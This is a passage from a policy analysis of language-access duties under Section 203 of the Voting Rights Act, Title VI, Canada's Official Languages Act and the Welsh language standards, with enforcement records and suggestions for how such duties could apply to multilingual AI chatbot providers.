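The act defines its four protected groups (Spanish, Asian, Native American and Alaskan Native) by ancestry, but the duty concerns language, so someone has to decide which languages each group needs. The Census Bureau narrows the choice by naming a more specific group for each place. Its 2021 list, published in the Federal Register as *Voting Rights Act Amendments of 2006, Determinations Under Section 203* (2021), includes Korean, Vietnamese and Navajo, where the language is obvious. The choice is harder for Filipino and Pueblo, also on the list, because Filipinos and Pueblo peoples speak several languages. The Justice Department leaves it to local officials to work out which language or dialect their voters can use.

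Three numbers decide whether a county is covered for a group. Let V be the number of voting-age citizens in the county, and M the number of those who belong to one language minority and have LEP. The county has to pass a size test:

M > 10,000 or M ÷ V > 5%

Coverage under Section 203 also depends on illiteracy, measured as the share of people who never completed fifth grade. The rate among those language-minority citizens must be higher than the rate among all voting-age citizens nationally.

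Congress added the 10,000-person test in 1992 as an alternative to the 5% test, because a large language community in a very populous county can fall well short of 5%. The 10,000-person test is easier to pass only in counties with more than 200,000 voting-age citizens. In a county with four million, 10,000 people are 0.25% of the total.

Language groups cannot be combined to meet the coverage threshold. If a county with 120,000 voting-age citizens had 4,000 Vietnamese speakers and 4,000 Chinese speakers with limited English proficiency, each group would make up 3.3% and neither would qualify for help, even though almost 7% of the electorate needed it.

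The illiteracy test is the oddest part of the formula. It comes from the argument about unequal schools, but it measures how long people went to school, in any country and any language. A retired engineer who studied in Hanoi and reads no English counts as literate. A community of well-schooled immigrants could therefore easily pass the size test and still get no language assistance, even though its members are no better able to use an English ballot than anyone else with limited English proficiency.

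States can also be covered, but only through the 5% test. A county in a covered state is exempt if the group's members with limited English proficiency make up less than 5% of the county's voting-age citizens, unless the county qualifies independently. State coverage therefore matters mostly for what the state publishes.

Under a separate rule for tribal lands, the bureau looks only at the American Indian or Alaska Native voting-age citizens within a reservation or similar area. If more than 5% of them speak one language and have LEP, and the group passes the illiteracy test, every county that contains any part of the area is covered. Suppose a reservation has 1,000 such citizens, 60 of whom speak mainly Navajo and have LEP. They make up 6% of the total, so if they also pass the illiteracy test, the election office in any county containing part of the reservation has to provide help in Navajo,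 even if 60 people are less than 0.1% of that county.

### The list

The director of the Census Bureau applies the formula to data from the American Community Survey (ACS), the bureau's continuous survey of households, and publishes a list of covered jurisdictions. Since 2006, the law has required a new list every five years. Jurisdictions added to the list take on Section 203 duties the day it is published, and those dropped from it lose them the same day. No court may review the determinations.

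The Census Bureau (2021) announced that the December 2021 Section 203 list had 331 counties and smaller jurisdictions, plus three states, up from 263 jurisdictions in 2016. The 331 are about 4% of the places the bureau assessed, but they include many of the most populous. According to the Native American Rights Fund's *2021 voter language assistance jurisdictions*, the list covered places in 30 states, with Minnesota and Ohio newly added. Los Angeles County had the most languages, at six: Spanish and the five that the list labels Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese, Cambodian and Filipino.

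The Census Bureau counts 24.2 million voting-age citizens in the covered language groups who live in covered places, including about 20.4 million Hispanic citizens. Many of them speak English well, so the number who need help must be far smaller. Center for Public Integrity's *In more places this year people can vote in their first language* overstates that number by describing the beneficiaries as more than 24 million voters with limited English. But in the same article, Frederick Vélez III Burgos of the Hispanic Federation argues that census data undercount Latinos in places like New York, which would leave some communities below a threshold they should have passed.

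### What a covered office has to provide

Section 203's central rule is that covered election offices must provide election materials in the minority language whenever they provide them in English. The rule applies to ballots and to "registration or voting notices, forms, instructions, assistance, or other materials or information" about the electoral process. The Justice Department's examples range from candidate qualification and voter pamphlets to polling place notices and absentee ballots. The rule covers all elections within the jurisdiction, including those for school boards, bond issues and special districts.

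The written material must be "clear, complete, and accurately translated", according to the Justice Department's *Voting Protections for Language Minority Citizens* (2024). Completeness matters here because of how chatbots fail in Spanish. If a county's English instructions explain who may witness a mail ballot and its Spanish instructions don't, the county has not met the standard, even if every Spanish sentence is true.

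Because the rule compares two languages, it requires a county to provide in Vietnamese only what it offers in English. A county that publishes no voter guide does not have to translate one. In theory, an office could therefore comply by offering less in English. But other laws limit how much it could cut, because they require counties to print ballots, register voters and announce elections regardless of translation costs. The parity rule works as well as it does partly because of these limits.

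Offices also have to help people in person, because many questions come up only when a voter is at a machine or finds that her name is missing from the rolls. Covered jurisdictions usually meet this duty with bilingual poll workers. Not every polling place needs them, and the Justice Department suggests deciding by how many members of the group are registered in a precinct and how well they speak English. It also expects trained staff at the courthouse or city hall to answer questions in the minority language, as they do in English.

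Most Native American languages were historically unwritten, and for those languages the act requires oral instructions and assistance instead of translated documents. The department's older guide tells officials to convey all of the information orally. The 2024 guide is more flexible and advises them to decide with the community how best to communicate, perhaps because several of these languages now have a written form that some speakers use.

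### A county with 6,500 Vietnamese speakers

Suppose a county has 120,000 voting-age citizens, and 6,500 of them are Vietnamese speakers with LEP. It misses the 10,000 mark by a long way, but

6,500 ÷ 120,000 = 5.4%

so it passes the size test. Suppose also that 300 of the 6,500, or 4.6%, never finished fifth grade, and that the national rate is lower. The county then passes the illiteracy test too, and the Census Bureau puts it on the list for Vietnamese.

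From that day, the county must provide its registration forms, sample ballots, ballots, mail-voting instructions, polling place signs and the election information on its website in Vietnamese. It also needs Vietnamese-speaking poll workers in the precincts where these voters live, and someone at the election office who can take their questions. If a small water district inside the county holds an election the following spring, that election must also be bilingual, even if hardly any Vietnamese speakers live in the district.

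New language requirements can take effect quickly. Sacramento County became covered for Vietnamese in the 2021 determinations, six months before the next statewide primary. California officials alerted the counties two days after the new list came out, in a memo titled *Language Requirements* (Miller, 2021).

The county in the example exceeds the 5% threshold by only 500 people, since 5% of its voting-age citizens is 6,000. It could lose its coverage even if no Vietnamese speakers left. If another 10,000 voting-age citizens moved in, all fluent in English, the 6,500 would be exactly 5% of 130,000, and the law requires more than 5%. At the next determination the county could stop printing Vietnamese ballots, although just as many people would need them.

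The 5.4% is also a survey estimate, with a margin of error of half a point, so the true share could be above or below the 5% threshold. The act treats the published figure as final. That is somewhat unfair to a community at 4.9%, but it keeps counties and voters from spending years in court arguing about sampling error. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot's accuracy gap was 4 points or 6 would also have to choose between treating an estimate as final and letting people dispute it.

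### If the 6,500 spoke Arabic or Haitian Creole

If the 6,500 citizens spoke Arabic instead, with the same level of English and the same schooling, Section 203 would require nothing for them. It would still require nothing if there were 30,000 of them, because Arab Americans do not belong to any of the four groups the law covers. The same is true for speakers of Haitian Creole and Somali.

Even with better data, Congress would have to amend the act before an Arabic speaker could benefit. Under President Biden, the government adopted a new standard for federal surveys that adds a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom earlier rules classified as white. The Census Bureau planned to add the category to the ACS in 2027 but dropped that plan in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

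The short list can be defended on the grounds that Congress had evidence that these four groups were excluded, and relied on its power to enforce constitutional guarantees against discrimination. But the list is hard to defend as an account of who needs help in 2026. A Somali speaker in Minneapolis with limited English proficiency has the same trouble with an English ballot as a Hmong speaker does.

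Some states and counties have gone further than Section 203 requires. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Asian American Communities Hail the Expansion Of Language Access* cites a California statute, a Cook County (Illinois) ordinance, and voluntary translation into Asian languages in two Georgia counties. Minnesota's 3% rule for census tracts doesn't depend on ancestry.

An Arabic speaker does have one federal right that doesn't depend on her ancestry or county. Section 208 of the act lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write choose anyone to help them except their employer, their union or an agent of either. This includes voters who cannot read English, so she can take her daughter into the voting booth to translate. In June 2026, however, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that ends an important means of enforcing Section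 208 in seven states (Wang, 2026, *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool*).

Section 4(e), which dates from 1965, protects people who went to school under the American flag in a language other than English, mainly in Puerto Rico. A state may not deny them the vote because they cannot read English if they completed sixth grade (or whatever grade the state requires). The right belongs to the individual, so a Puerto Rican voter has it even in a county where few other people speak Spanish. Courts have used Section 4(e) to require Spanish ballots in places that Section 203 does not cover.

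### The overdue list and the census proposals

The last two lists came out on December 5, 2016 and December 8, 2021, so the next is due about now. No new list seems to have appeared as of December 5, 2026, and the 2021 list still applies.

The Census Bureau (2026) announced on December 4 that the ACS estimates for 2021 to 2025 will come out in January 2027. That date would affect the new list only if the bureau decided to use those estimates. The 2021 determinations used surveys from 2015 to 2019, and with the same lag the new ones would use surveys from 2020 to 2024.

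In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to leave noncitizens without a green card out of the 2030 count and to stop asking about race and ethnicity on the census form. Its proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would apply to the short census form and any other questionnaire used for the count. Comments closed on November 2, according to the National Association of Counties' *NACo submits comments on Census Bureau's proposed rule* (2026), and lawsuits are likely if the rule becomes final.

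The proposal would keep the race and ethnicity questions on the ACS, which supply the Section 203 data directly. Leaving out noncitizens would not change the formula, which counts only citizens. But the proposal could still make the data less reliable. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, says in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) that the ten-year census is the benchmark for all other samples. If it no longer recorded how many Asian or Hispanic residents a county has, the bureau would have less to check its survey estimates against. Lowenthal also calls the ACS race data too coarse for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. That may be true for drawing districts, but Section 203 has relied on the ACS for years.

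Any such damage would take years to affect the list. With the usual lag, the list due in 2031 would rest on surveys from 2025 to 2029, all taken before the 2030 census. The first list based on later surveys would come in 2036, four years after Section 203 expires. Changes to the ACS would affect the list sooner. The Census Project's *December 2025 Census Project Update* (2026) describes a House spending bill that would make the survey voluntary and restrict the bureau's follow-up with people who do not respond. Fewer responses would make the estimates less precise, especially for groups that are small by the standards of a national survey, such as a community of 6,500 people.

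### What could carry over to an AI provider

A threshold of ten thousand voting-age citizens is sensible for a county, but applied nationally it would cover a great many languages. For AI providers, a regulator could instead set a higher national number or count a chatbot's users. Counting users would not require a census, because a provider can see what language each question is in. But people stop asking questions in a language if the answers are bad, so a provider could fall below the threshold because its service was poor. Counting speakers in the population avoids this problem.

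An official list of languages would be easier to adopt. All providers would learn at the same time which languages are covered, and none could decide for itself which languages it "supports". The list would have to name languages instead of ancestries, and there would be no reason to limit it to Section 203's four groups unless a legislature wanted to restrict the duty to communities with a history of exclusion. Updating the list every five years seems about right for tracking population changes, though a provider may replace its models several times in that period.

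The principle of parity with English could also apply to AI providers, but checking it would require a different method. A bilingual reader can compare a county's English and Vietnamese leaflets in an afternoon. A chatbot has no English original, so a reviewer would have to compare its accuracy statistically across many answers in each language. The provider also lacks the county's legal obligation to publish something in English, so it would be freer to reach parity by reducing what it offers in English.

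Section 203's geographic limits would be hard to apply to AI providers. The law can require a lot of a county partly because the county only has to explain its own elections. In 2021 the Census Bureau assessed 2,920 counties and 5,120 smaller jurisdictions, and a chatbot may get a question about any of them, often without knowing where the user lives. If a provider's duty applied only in the 331 covered places, the provider would have to work out each user's location to decide how careful to be. Applying the duty everywhere would be simpler and would help the Vietnamese speaker whose county, at 4.9%, falls just below the 5% threshold, but it would be a much larger duty than any election office has.

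Unlike an election office, an AI provider has no fixed set of documents to translate. The nearest substitute might be to require a chatbot to answer a fixed set of questions completely in every listed language. These could include how to register, who may witness a ballot and when it must arrive.

The closest match to a chatbot in Section 203 is probably the bilingual poll worker, who also answers whatever people ask. Nobody grades a sample of her answers in Vietnamese against a colleague's in English. The Justice Department's guidance focuses on whether the county has enough bilingual workers, has assigned them to the right precincts and has trained them. A provider could have a similar duty to prepare, by testing its model in each listed language before an election and giving it current official information to work from.

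## What public services must provide in the United States, Canada and Wales

Section 203 covers only elections. If our Minneapolis voter wants a housing voucher or a driver's license, whether anyone has to help her in Spanish depends on other laws. In the United States, those laws have never required equal service. They require "meaningful access", meaning reasonable steps so that people with limited English proficiency can use a service. Since March 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing most of the rules and guidance behind that standard. Canada and Wales have a stronger standard, but only for their official languages.

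### How a ban on discrimination came to cover language

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. It does not mention language. The ban is a condition of the funding, so it does not apply to organizations that receive none. Few public services are exempt, because states, counties, school districts, police forces and housing authorities nearly all receive federal grants.

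In 1970 the federal department then in charge of education told school districts that neglecting students who spoke no English could be national origin discrimination. The Supreme Court agreed four years later, in *Lau v. Nichols*. San Francisco had about 2,800 students of Chinese ancestry who did not speak English, and it gave extra English lessons to only about 1,000. The others sat in ordinary classes. The Court said that giving them the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else was not equal treatment, because a child who cannot understand the lessons is shut out of them.

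The Court did not tell San Francisco what to do instead. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that he agreed with the result because of the number of students involved, and that he might have voted the other way if the case had concerned a single child who spoke only German or Polish. Later rules also left the choice of method to the local agency and took the size of the language group into account.

President Clinton extended the principle across the federal government in August 2000 with Executive Order 13166. The order required federal agencies to work out how people with limited English proficiency (LEP) could use the services that the agencies run themselves, such as Social Security offices and tax helplines. It also required every agency that gives out grants to write guidance for the recipients. Title VI supported only the second requirement, because it applies to recipients of federal aid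 and not to the federal government's own programs. A later president could therefore remove the general duty on federal agencies just by revoking the order.

### The four factors

The Justice Department published its guidance for recipients in 2002, and other departments adopted versions of it. Recipients were to decide how much language help to give by weighing four factors, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"* lists:

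- the number or proportion of people with LEP whom the program encounters
- how often they come into contact with it
- the nature and importance of the service
- the resources available and the cost

An imaginary housing authority serves 12,000 people. Among those with limited English proficiency (LEP), 1,500 speak Spanish, 700 speak Somali, and 40 speak Karen, a language of Myanmar. Staff deal with Spanish speakers every day and with Karen speakers a few times a year. The service is very important because a family that misses a letter about its yearly income review could lose its apartment. The authority has a small budget, but telephone interpreters charge by the minute.

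On these facts, the authority should probably hire Spanish-speaking staff, translate its main letters and forms into Spanish and Somali, and use a telephone interpreter for a Karen speaker. It could announce its gardening contest only in English.

Under the guidance, a recipient also had strong evidence that it met its duty on written documents if it translated the vital ones for every language group that made up at least 5% of the people it served or 1,000 people, whichever was less. For the housing authority the cutoff is 600 people, so Spanish and Somali qualify and Karen does not. If a group reached 5% but had fewer than 50 people, the recipient needed only to give it written notice, in its own language, of the right to a free interpreter. A recipient that translated less than this could still argue that the four factors justified what it had done.

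This duty was broader than Section 203 but vaguer. It applied to Somali, Arabic and Haitian Creole as much as to Spanish, and it counted noncitizens. An election office can look up its required languages on a federal list, but a housing authority had to decide for itself which languages to cover and might learn of a mistake only from an investigator.

A regulator could apply the four factors to an AI provider with little change. Providers can count the questions they get in each language, rules about voting are important, and Google has far more resources than a county housing authority. But the factors don't set a minimum score, so a regulator couldn't use the 2002 guidance to determine whether GPT-5.5's 82% in Spanish is meaningful access.

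### What *Sandoval* took away

If a license bureau gives its written test only in English because that is cheaper, many immigrants will fail it even though nobody intended to exclude them. A neutral rule that harms one group more than others has a disparate impact, even without proof of intent. For decades, the federal regulations implementing Title VI banned such effects as well as deliberate discrimination.

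Martha Sandoval sued Alabama over its English-only driver's license test, on behalf of others who could not take it in English. Two lower courts ruled for her, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that individuals can sue to enforce Title VI itself, but that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination. Because the regulations forbid more than the statute does, the majority concluded that the right to sue under the statute does not extend to them.

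The Court assumed that the regulations were valid and did not decide whether Alabama's test was lawful. After 2001, federal agencies could still investigate a recipient of federal funds over disparate impact and threaten its funding, but a person turned away by an English-only office could not sue on that ground. She could only complain to an agency, which might not act.

The duty therefore depended on whether the people running the agencies chose to enforce it. The Department of Justice (2025) described its own enforcement of the disparate-impact rules after *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds from 2020 to 2024, but made about 5,900 funding awards in 2023 alone.

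### The reversal since March 2025

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked Clinton's order. The new order did not require any agency to stop providing services in other languages, but some did. Later that month, Government Executive reported that the administration had canceled a contract for interpreting calls to the immigration service, and that under new instructions, staff would end a call if they were not fluent in the caller's language.

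The Justice Department withdrew its four-factor 2002 guidance in April. On July 14, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent all federal agencies a Justice Department memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). It announced that the department would phase out its own "unnecessary multilingual offerings" and encouraged other agencies to consider which programs they could run only in English. Bondi wrote that any translation an agency keeps because its mission depends on it should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. The department also suspended LEP.gov, where it had collected language-access advice for agencies and recipients.

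The memo also bears on chatbots, because in it Bondi encourages agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. It contains no accuracy test and does not mention human review. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* pointed out that the government's own advice on translation technology is stricter, in that a competent human translator should check every translation. The note about the English version makes this worse, because if the Spanish text has the wrong deadline, the agency can point to the English one, which the reader needed a translation to understand.

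On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice removed the ban on disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The rule took effect that day without a public comment period, because the department relied on an exception for rules about grants. The Department of Transportation has since adopted a matching rule. The Alabama licensing agency that Sandoval sued took money from both departments. After 2001, either department could still have pursued the agency over an English-only test without finding intent to discriminate, but the new rules require that finding.

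Other departments have also withdrawn guidance. The Department of Education withdrew its main letter on English learners in August 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2026) ended that department's language guidance on July 14, 2026, exactly one year after Bondi's memo. By early November 2026, the Justice and Education Departments had withdrawn seven more civil rights documents, some on English learners, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

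Bondi had promised new guidance within 180 days, or by January 2026. In November 2026, the Justice Department published a memo on English in federal agency business, which is open for comment until January 11 (Williams, 2026, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*). The memo may be the promised guidance, about ten months late.

### The government's reasons and the replies

The policy case for putting English first rests on unity and savings. In *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump's Executive Order*, Bondi calls the old policies wasteful, and Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon argues that putting English first will help new Americans and strengthen civic unity. In her memo, Bondi adds that using a single language keeps forms and notices consistent, and she suggests that agencies spend the savings on teaching English.

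Teaching English is a reasonable aim, but it does not replace translation in the short run. An adult may need years to learn enough English to follow a benefits letter, but have only ten days to reply to it. The savings are also hard to judge because the memo doesn't give figures for what translation costs or what agencies would save. Representatives Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), with dozens of colleagues, asked for an analysis of these costs and savings in August. They expect a loss on tax forms at least, because taxpayers who cannot understand them make more mistakes or do not file. They also asked how agencies would check the accuracy of AI translations and what remedy a person would have if a translation differed from the English.

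The first of the two legal arguments is that language is not national origin. Bondi cites a 1983 decision that let the government give English-only forms to Hispanic applicants for disability benefits, and a 2004 decision that a California police force had not discriminated by national origin when it failed to provide interpreters for Hmong crime victims. On this view, a language rule breaks the law only if it is a cover for targeting a nationality. Other courts have seen a closer link between language and national origin, and Bondi's footnotes list some of their rulings, including one from Florida in 2017.

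Bondi also claims that *Sandoval* overruled *Lau*. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) replies that *Sandoval* did not address language access and did not change rights under Title VI. Chu and her colleagues call Bondi's claim false.

The government's argument about *Lau*'s reasoning is stronger, because the majority in *Sandoval* said the Court had since rejected *Lau*'s reading of Title VI as a ban on unintended effects. The critics are right that the Court has never reversed *Lau*'s result, and that schools have a separate duty under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974. But no such statute covers housing authorities. A tenant who sued today would have to prove intent, meaning that the authority adopted a policy because it hurts Somali speakers, not just that it knew of the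 harm.

The department added a constitutional argument for the December 2025 rule. It argued that a recipient that can lose funding over unequal results has to track results by race and may start adjusting its decisions to even them out, which is itself discrimination. This is a serious worry in hiring or college admissions, where accepting one person can mean rejecting another. It is much weaker for translation, because a housing authority that prints a form in Somali does not sort anyone by race, and English speakers lose only a small share of the budget.

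The department conceded that its rule might leave some problems unaddressed, and noted that unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent. The change still matters for chatbots, because an unplanned 16-point accuracy gap is a clear example of disparate impact and so fits best under the part of Title VI law that the government has been repealing.

### What is left in the United States

Title VI still stands, since only Congress can repeal it. The executive order and Bondi's memo address federal agencies, and the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that they do not change what state and local recipients of federal money owe. Quintero Bonilla (2026), in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*, makes the same point about recipients of Homeland Security money, whose obligations remain even though their guidance is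 gone. This is correct, but private people cannot enforce these obligations and the responsible department no longer wants to, so a housing authority has little reason to keep paying interpreters.

Health care has firmer rules. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers nearly all hospitals, clinics and insurers. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, December 2025) explains that these providers must take reasonable steps to give meaningful access to each person with limited English proficiency they are likely to serve. They must also announce free language help in English and at least 15 other languages, and have a qualified human review machine translations of critical texts. These are binding regulations, so the government cannot drop them as easily as it dropped the 2002 guidance.

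In January 2026 four members of Congress introduced a bill to protect language access at federal agencies and reopen LEP.gov (Hanson, *Language Access Bill Targets Trump's English-Only Order*, 2026). A White House spokesperson told The Washington Times (2026) that the English-language policy "promotes unity" and makes government more consistent.

States and cities also have their own language laws, which do not depend on Title VI. A 1973 California law requires state agencies to employ bilingual staff and translate materials where at least 5% of the people a local office serves belong to one non-English-speaking group. The District of Columbia's Language Access Act of 2004 requires agencies to translate vital documents when a language group reaches 3% of the people an agency serves or 500 people, whichever is less. A 2022 New York law requires state agencies to translate vital documents into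 the 12 most common languages among residents with LEP.

New York City's Local Law 30 of 2017 requires city agencies to translate their most common documents into ten languages and offer telephone interpreting in at least 100. Translated forms are expensive to prepare and keep current, so the city pays for them only in languages that many people will use. It can offer interpreting in more languages because it pays for an interpreter only when somebody calls.

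These laws apply to named languages or to languages with enough speakers, so nobody has to prove that language is a proxy for national origin, and no president can revoke them. But their coverage varies by place. A Somali speaker in Washington, D.C. may have a right to a translated form that her cousin in another state lacks, even though the same federal program funds services for both of them. The laws specify documents, interpreters and staff, but they do not set an accuracy rate and were mostly written on the assumption that translations would be good.

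### Canada and equal quality

Canadian federal law bases language rights on a language's official status instead of the speaker's need. English and French are the official languages, and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives them equal status in federal institutions. A French speaker in Ottawa can insist on service in French even if they speak flawless English. In *R. v. Beaulac* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an accused man's command of English had no bearing on his right to a trial in French, and that administrative inconvenience was no reason to refuse him one.

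Canada's Official Languages Act, which Parliament passed in 1969 and replaced in 1988, requires federal institutions to serve people in English and French at their head offices. They must do the same at any other office where there is significant demand or where the nature of the office makes it reasonable. Regulations define significant demand largely by the size of the local language minority. Elections Canada must offer both languages at all its offices. The Act protects speakers of either language, so in Quebec English speakers benefit most.

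The Supreme Court of Canada considered what "equal" means in *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009). The federal government paid a local office in the Simcoe area of Ontario to help small businesses and community projects. The office's services in French were poor, so French speakers had set up their own organization. Raymond DesRochers, who worked for it, argued that French speakers were not getting equal service. The government could have answered that equality means offering French speakers the same program in French.

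The Court rejected that narrow reading. Justice Louise Charron wrote that equality must be substantive and that identical services will not always achieve it. What equality requires depends on the nature and purpose of the service. A program for developing local communities may have to involve French speakers in its design, because a plan designed for the English-speaking majority might be of little use to them even in perfect French. A faithful translation is probably enough for a passport form.

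DesRochers still lost, because by then the office had made an effort to reach French speakers and the evidence did not show that its service to them remained inferior. The Court also found that the act does not guarantee a minimum quality of service. A service that is equally bad in English and French may breach some other rule, but not the principle of linguistic equality. An equal-accuracy rule for chatbots would likewise allow providers to comply by making answers worse in the better-served language.

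Substantive equality suggests that speakers of different languages may need different information, which an accuracy score can miss. An English speaker who asks where to vote needs an address, but a Spanish speaker may also need the office's English name to recognize the sign on the door. A Spanish answer that matches the English one fact for fact could still leave her at the wrong building. A test based on the *DesRochers* principle would let the reference answers differ between languages, though this would make the test more complex.

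### Wales and "no less favorably"

In the 2021 census, about 538,000 people in Wales, or 17.8% of those aged three and over, said they could speak Welsh. Nearly all of them also speak English, so a test based on need would not entitle most of them to services in Welsh. The Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 applies regardless of need. It makes Welsh an official language and bases its duties on the principle that Welsh should be treated no less favorably than English.

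The Measure also created the office of Welsh Language Commissioner, who gives each public body a compliance notice listing the standards it must meet and the date from which each applies. A council typically has to answer a Welsh letter in Welsh, make every page of its website available and fully functional in Welsh, and ensure that its apps and self-service machines work fully in Welsh.

The duty does not depend on a minimum number of Welsh speakers, so a council in an area where few people speak Welsh still gets a notice, though perhaps a less demanding one. A body can raise cost at this stage by challenging a standard as unreasonable or disproportionate, first before the Commissioner and then on appeal to a tribunal. Once the standard applies, the body cannot cite its budget to excuse a broken Welsh web page. This is tidier than the American approach, in which resources are one of the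 four factors and an agency can raise them at any time.

If a Welsh council put a chatbot on its website, the standards for websites would presumably apply to it. A chatbot that gave the deadline for a council tax discount in English but omitted it in Welsh would plainly treat Welsh less favorably. How the principle applies to a statistical gap is less obvious. The standards don't specify an acceptable difference, so a council whose chatbot gave complete answers 90% of the time in English and 87% in Welsh might technically be in breach, even though no single user could notice the difference.

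### The standards side by side

| Standard | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Level required | Is cost a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 203 (US elections) | Covered states, counties and towns | Size and illiteracy rate of a listed group | The same election information as in English | No |
| Title VI guidance, 2002–2025 (US services) | Recipients of federal money | The four factors | Meaningful access | Yes, as one factor |
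| Official Languages Act (Canada) | Federal institutions | Head office, significant demand or nature of the office | Substantively equal quality | Not once the duty applies |
| Welsh language standards | Public bodies with a compliance notice | The notice itself | No less favorable than English | Only in a challenge to the standard |

The stronger standards cover fewer languages. Canada and Wales can require equality because each institution has to work in only two languages and can hire staff and translators for both. The 2002 guidance could cover every language spoken in the United States only because it called for reasonable steps. A law that held a chatbot to the Canadian standard in 50 languages would combine equality with broad coverage, the two most expensive features, and no government in this comparison has tried that.

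The duties also have different reasons behind them, so an argument for one does not necessarily support another. French has equal standing in Canada because of a constitutional settlement, and Welsh has it in Wales because of national policy, even when the speaker could manage in English. Title VI protects a Somali speaker in the United States because a form in English can keep her from getting a service. AI providers have made no settlement with any language community, so a legislature would have to give a language equal status before a duty modeled on Canada's could apply to them. The American reason applies to AI providers more easily, since an incomplete answer in Spanish can keep someone from getting a service whether an agency or an AI system produced it. But that reason alone supports only meaningful access, and anyone who wants equal accuracy has to explain why an answer that people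 can act on is not sufficient.

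## How the duties have been enforced, and with what effect

The Civil Rights Division of the US Justice Department has done most of the enforcement of Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act, suing election offices in bursts with long gaps between them. The act had covered Union County, New Jersey, for more than 30 years before the division sued the county over its help for Spanish speakers. For other public services, enforcement usually starts when someone complains to a federal agency in the United States or to a language commissioner in Canada or Wales.

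### Forty-one lawsuits

The Justice Department's *Cases Raising Claims Under The Language Minority Provisions* lists 41 lawsuits by the department, dating from 1988 to 2024.

| Years | Lawsuits filed |
|---|---|
| 1988–2002 | 5 |
| 2003 | 2 |
| 2004 | 5 |
| 2005 | 6 |
| 2006 | 5 |
| 2007 | 8 |
| 2008–2012 | 8 |
| 2013–2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 |

Nearly two-thirds of the suits (26) date from 2003 to 2007. After April 2012 the department filed none for 11 years. The 2007 peak is a little misleading, because five of that year's eight suits were filed on the same day against one small Texas city and four Texas school districts.

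The number of suits probably depended on how the division's leaders chose to use their lawyers. Party politics doesn't explain the pattern well. The burst came under President George W. Bush, and the gap lasted through Obama's second term, Trump's first and the first two years of Biden's. New coverage lists don't explain it either, since the burst followed the 2002 list but nothing similar followed those of 2011 and 2016.

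The list omits private lawsuits and any problems the department settled by letter, so the 11-year gap does not mean that the department did nothing, nor is it evidence of good compliance. The department last updated the list in July 2024, but no newer suit seems to have come to light.

Spanish was the only language at issue in 32 of the 41 cases. Five involved at least one Asian language, and four, all in New Mexico, involved Navajo or Keres, a Pueblo language. Almost every case ended in a settlement, usually a consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge enters as an enforceable court order. The department often filed the complaint and the settlement on the same day. This is quick and cheap, but it means courts have rarely had to decide how good a county's Spanish has to be.

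Some cases continued for years after a settlement. The department sued New Mexico and Sandoval County in 1988 over voting information in Keres and Navajo, and a court was still approving new terms for the county in 2011. A similar case against Cibola County began in 1993 and produced agreements that ran until 2013.

### Union County, from complaint to expiry

Section 203 has covered Union County for Spanish since September 1992, and the department wrote to the county about its obligations after each new list. By late 2021 the county had an estimated 27,850 Spanish-speaking voting-age citizens with limited English proficiency.

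The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2023), filed on May 9, alleged that the election board had not recruited and trained enough bilingual poll workers. It also alleged that the county had failed to get Spanish ballots, sample ballots and website information to the voters who needed them, and that poll workers had stopped voters from bringing a helper of their choice. The complaint gave no dates, polling places or count of the voters affected. The board maintained that it had done its best to recruit bilingual workers. The county settled the same day without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the evidence.

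Three federal judges approved the settlement in June 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Consent Decree and Order* (2023) is much more specific than Section 203. On Election Day, the board must assign bilingual poll workers according to how many registered voters in an election district have Spanish surnames:

- 100 to 249 voters: at least one bilingual poll worker
- 250 to 499 voters: at least two
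- 500 or more voters: at least three

Other bilingual officials must be on call to travel to any district, and voters must be able to reach one by telephone whenever the polls are open. Surnames are a crude measure of who needs help, since a fourth-generation Garcia may speak no Spanish and a Puerto Rican voter named Fischer would not be counted. But the county can count Spanish surnames from its own voter list, and the decree lets the two sides change the staffing if they have better information about need.

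The county must also print English and Spanish on the same document where it can, so that nobody has to ask for a Spanish version. The board and the county clerk must each appoint a bilingual coordinator. The board's coordinator chairs an advisory group, with members invited from organizations that serve Spanish speakers, and the board must explain in writing why it rejects any of the group's suggestions. The clerk and the board must use translators, who work with the coordinators and the group to make the Spanish "complete, accurate, and linguistically competent". The decree does not set a maximum error rate.

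Before each election, the board sends the department a list of its polling places and poll workers, noting which workers are bilingual. Afterwards the board reports which bilingual officials did not turn up and what complaints it received about language help. If the department finds a possible violation and the two sides can't resolve it within 30 days, the department can go back to court. Federal observers may also enter any polling place, question officials and watch them help any voter who doesn't object.

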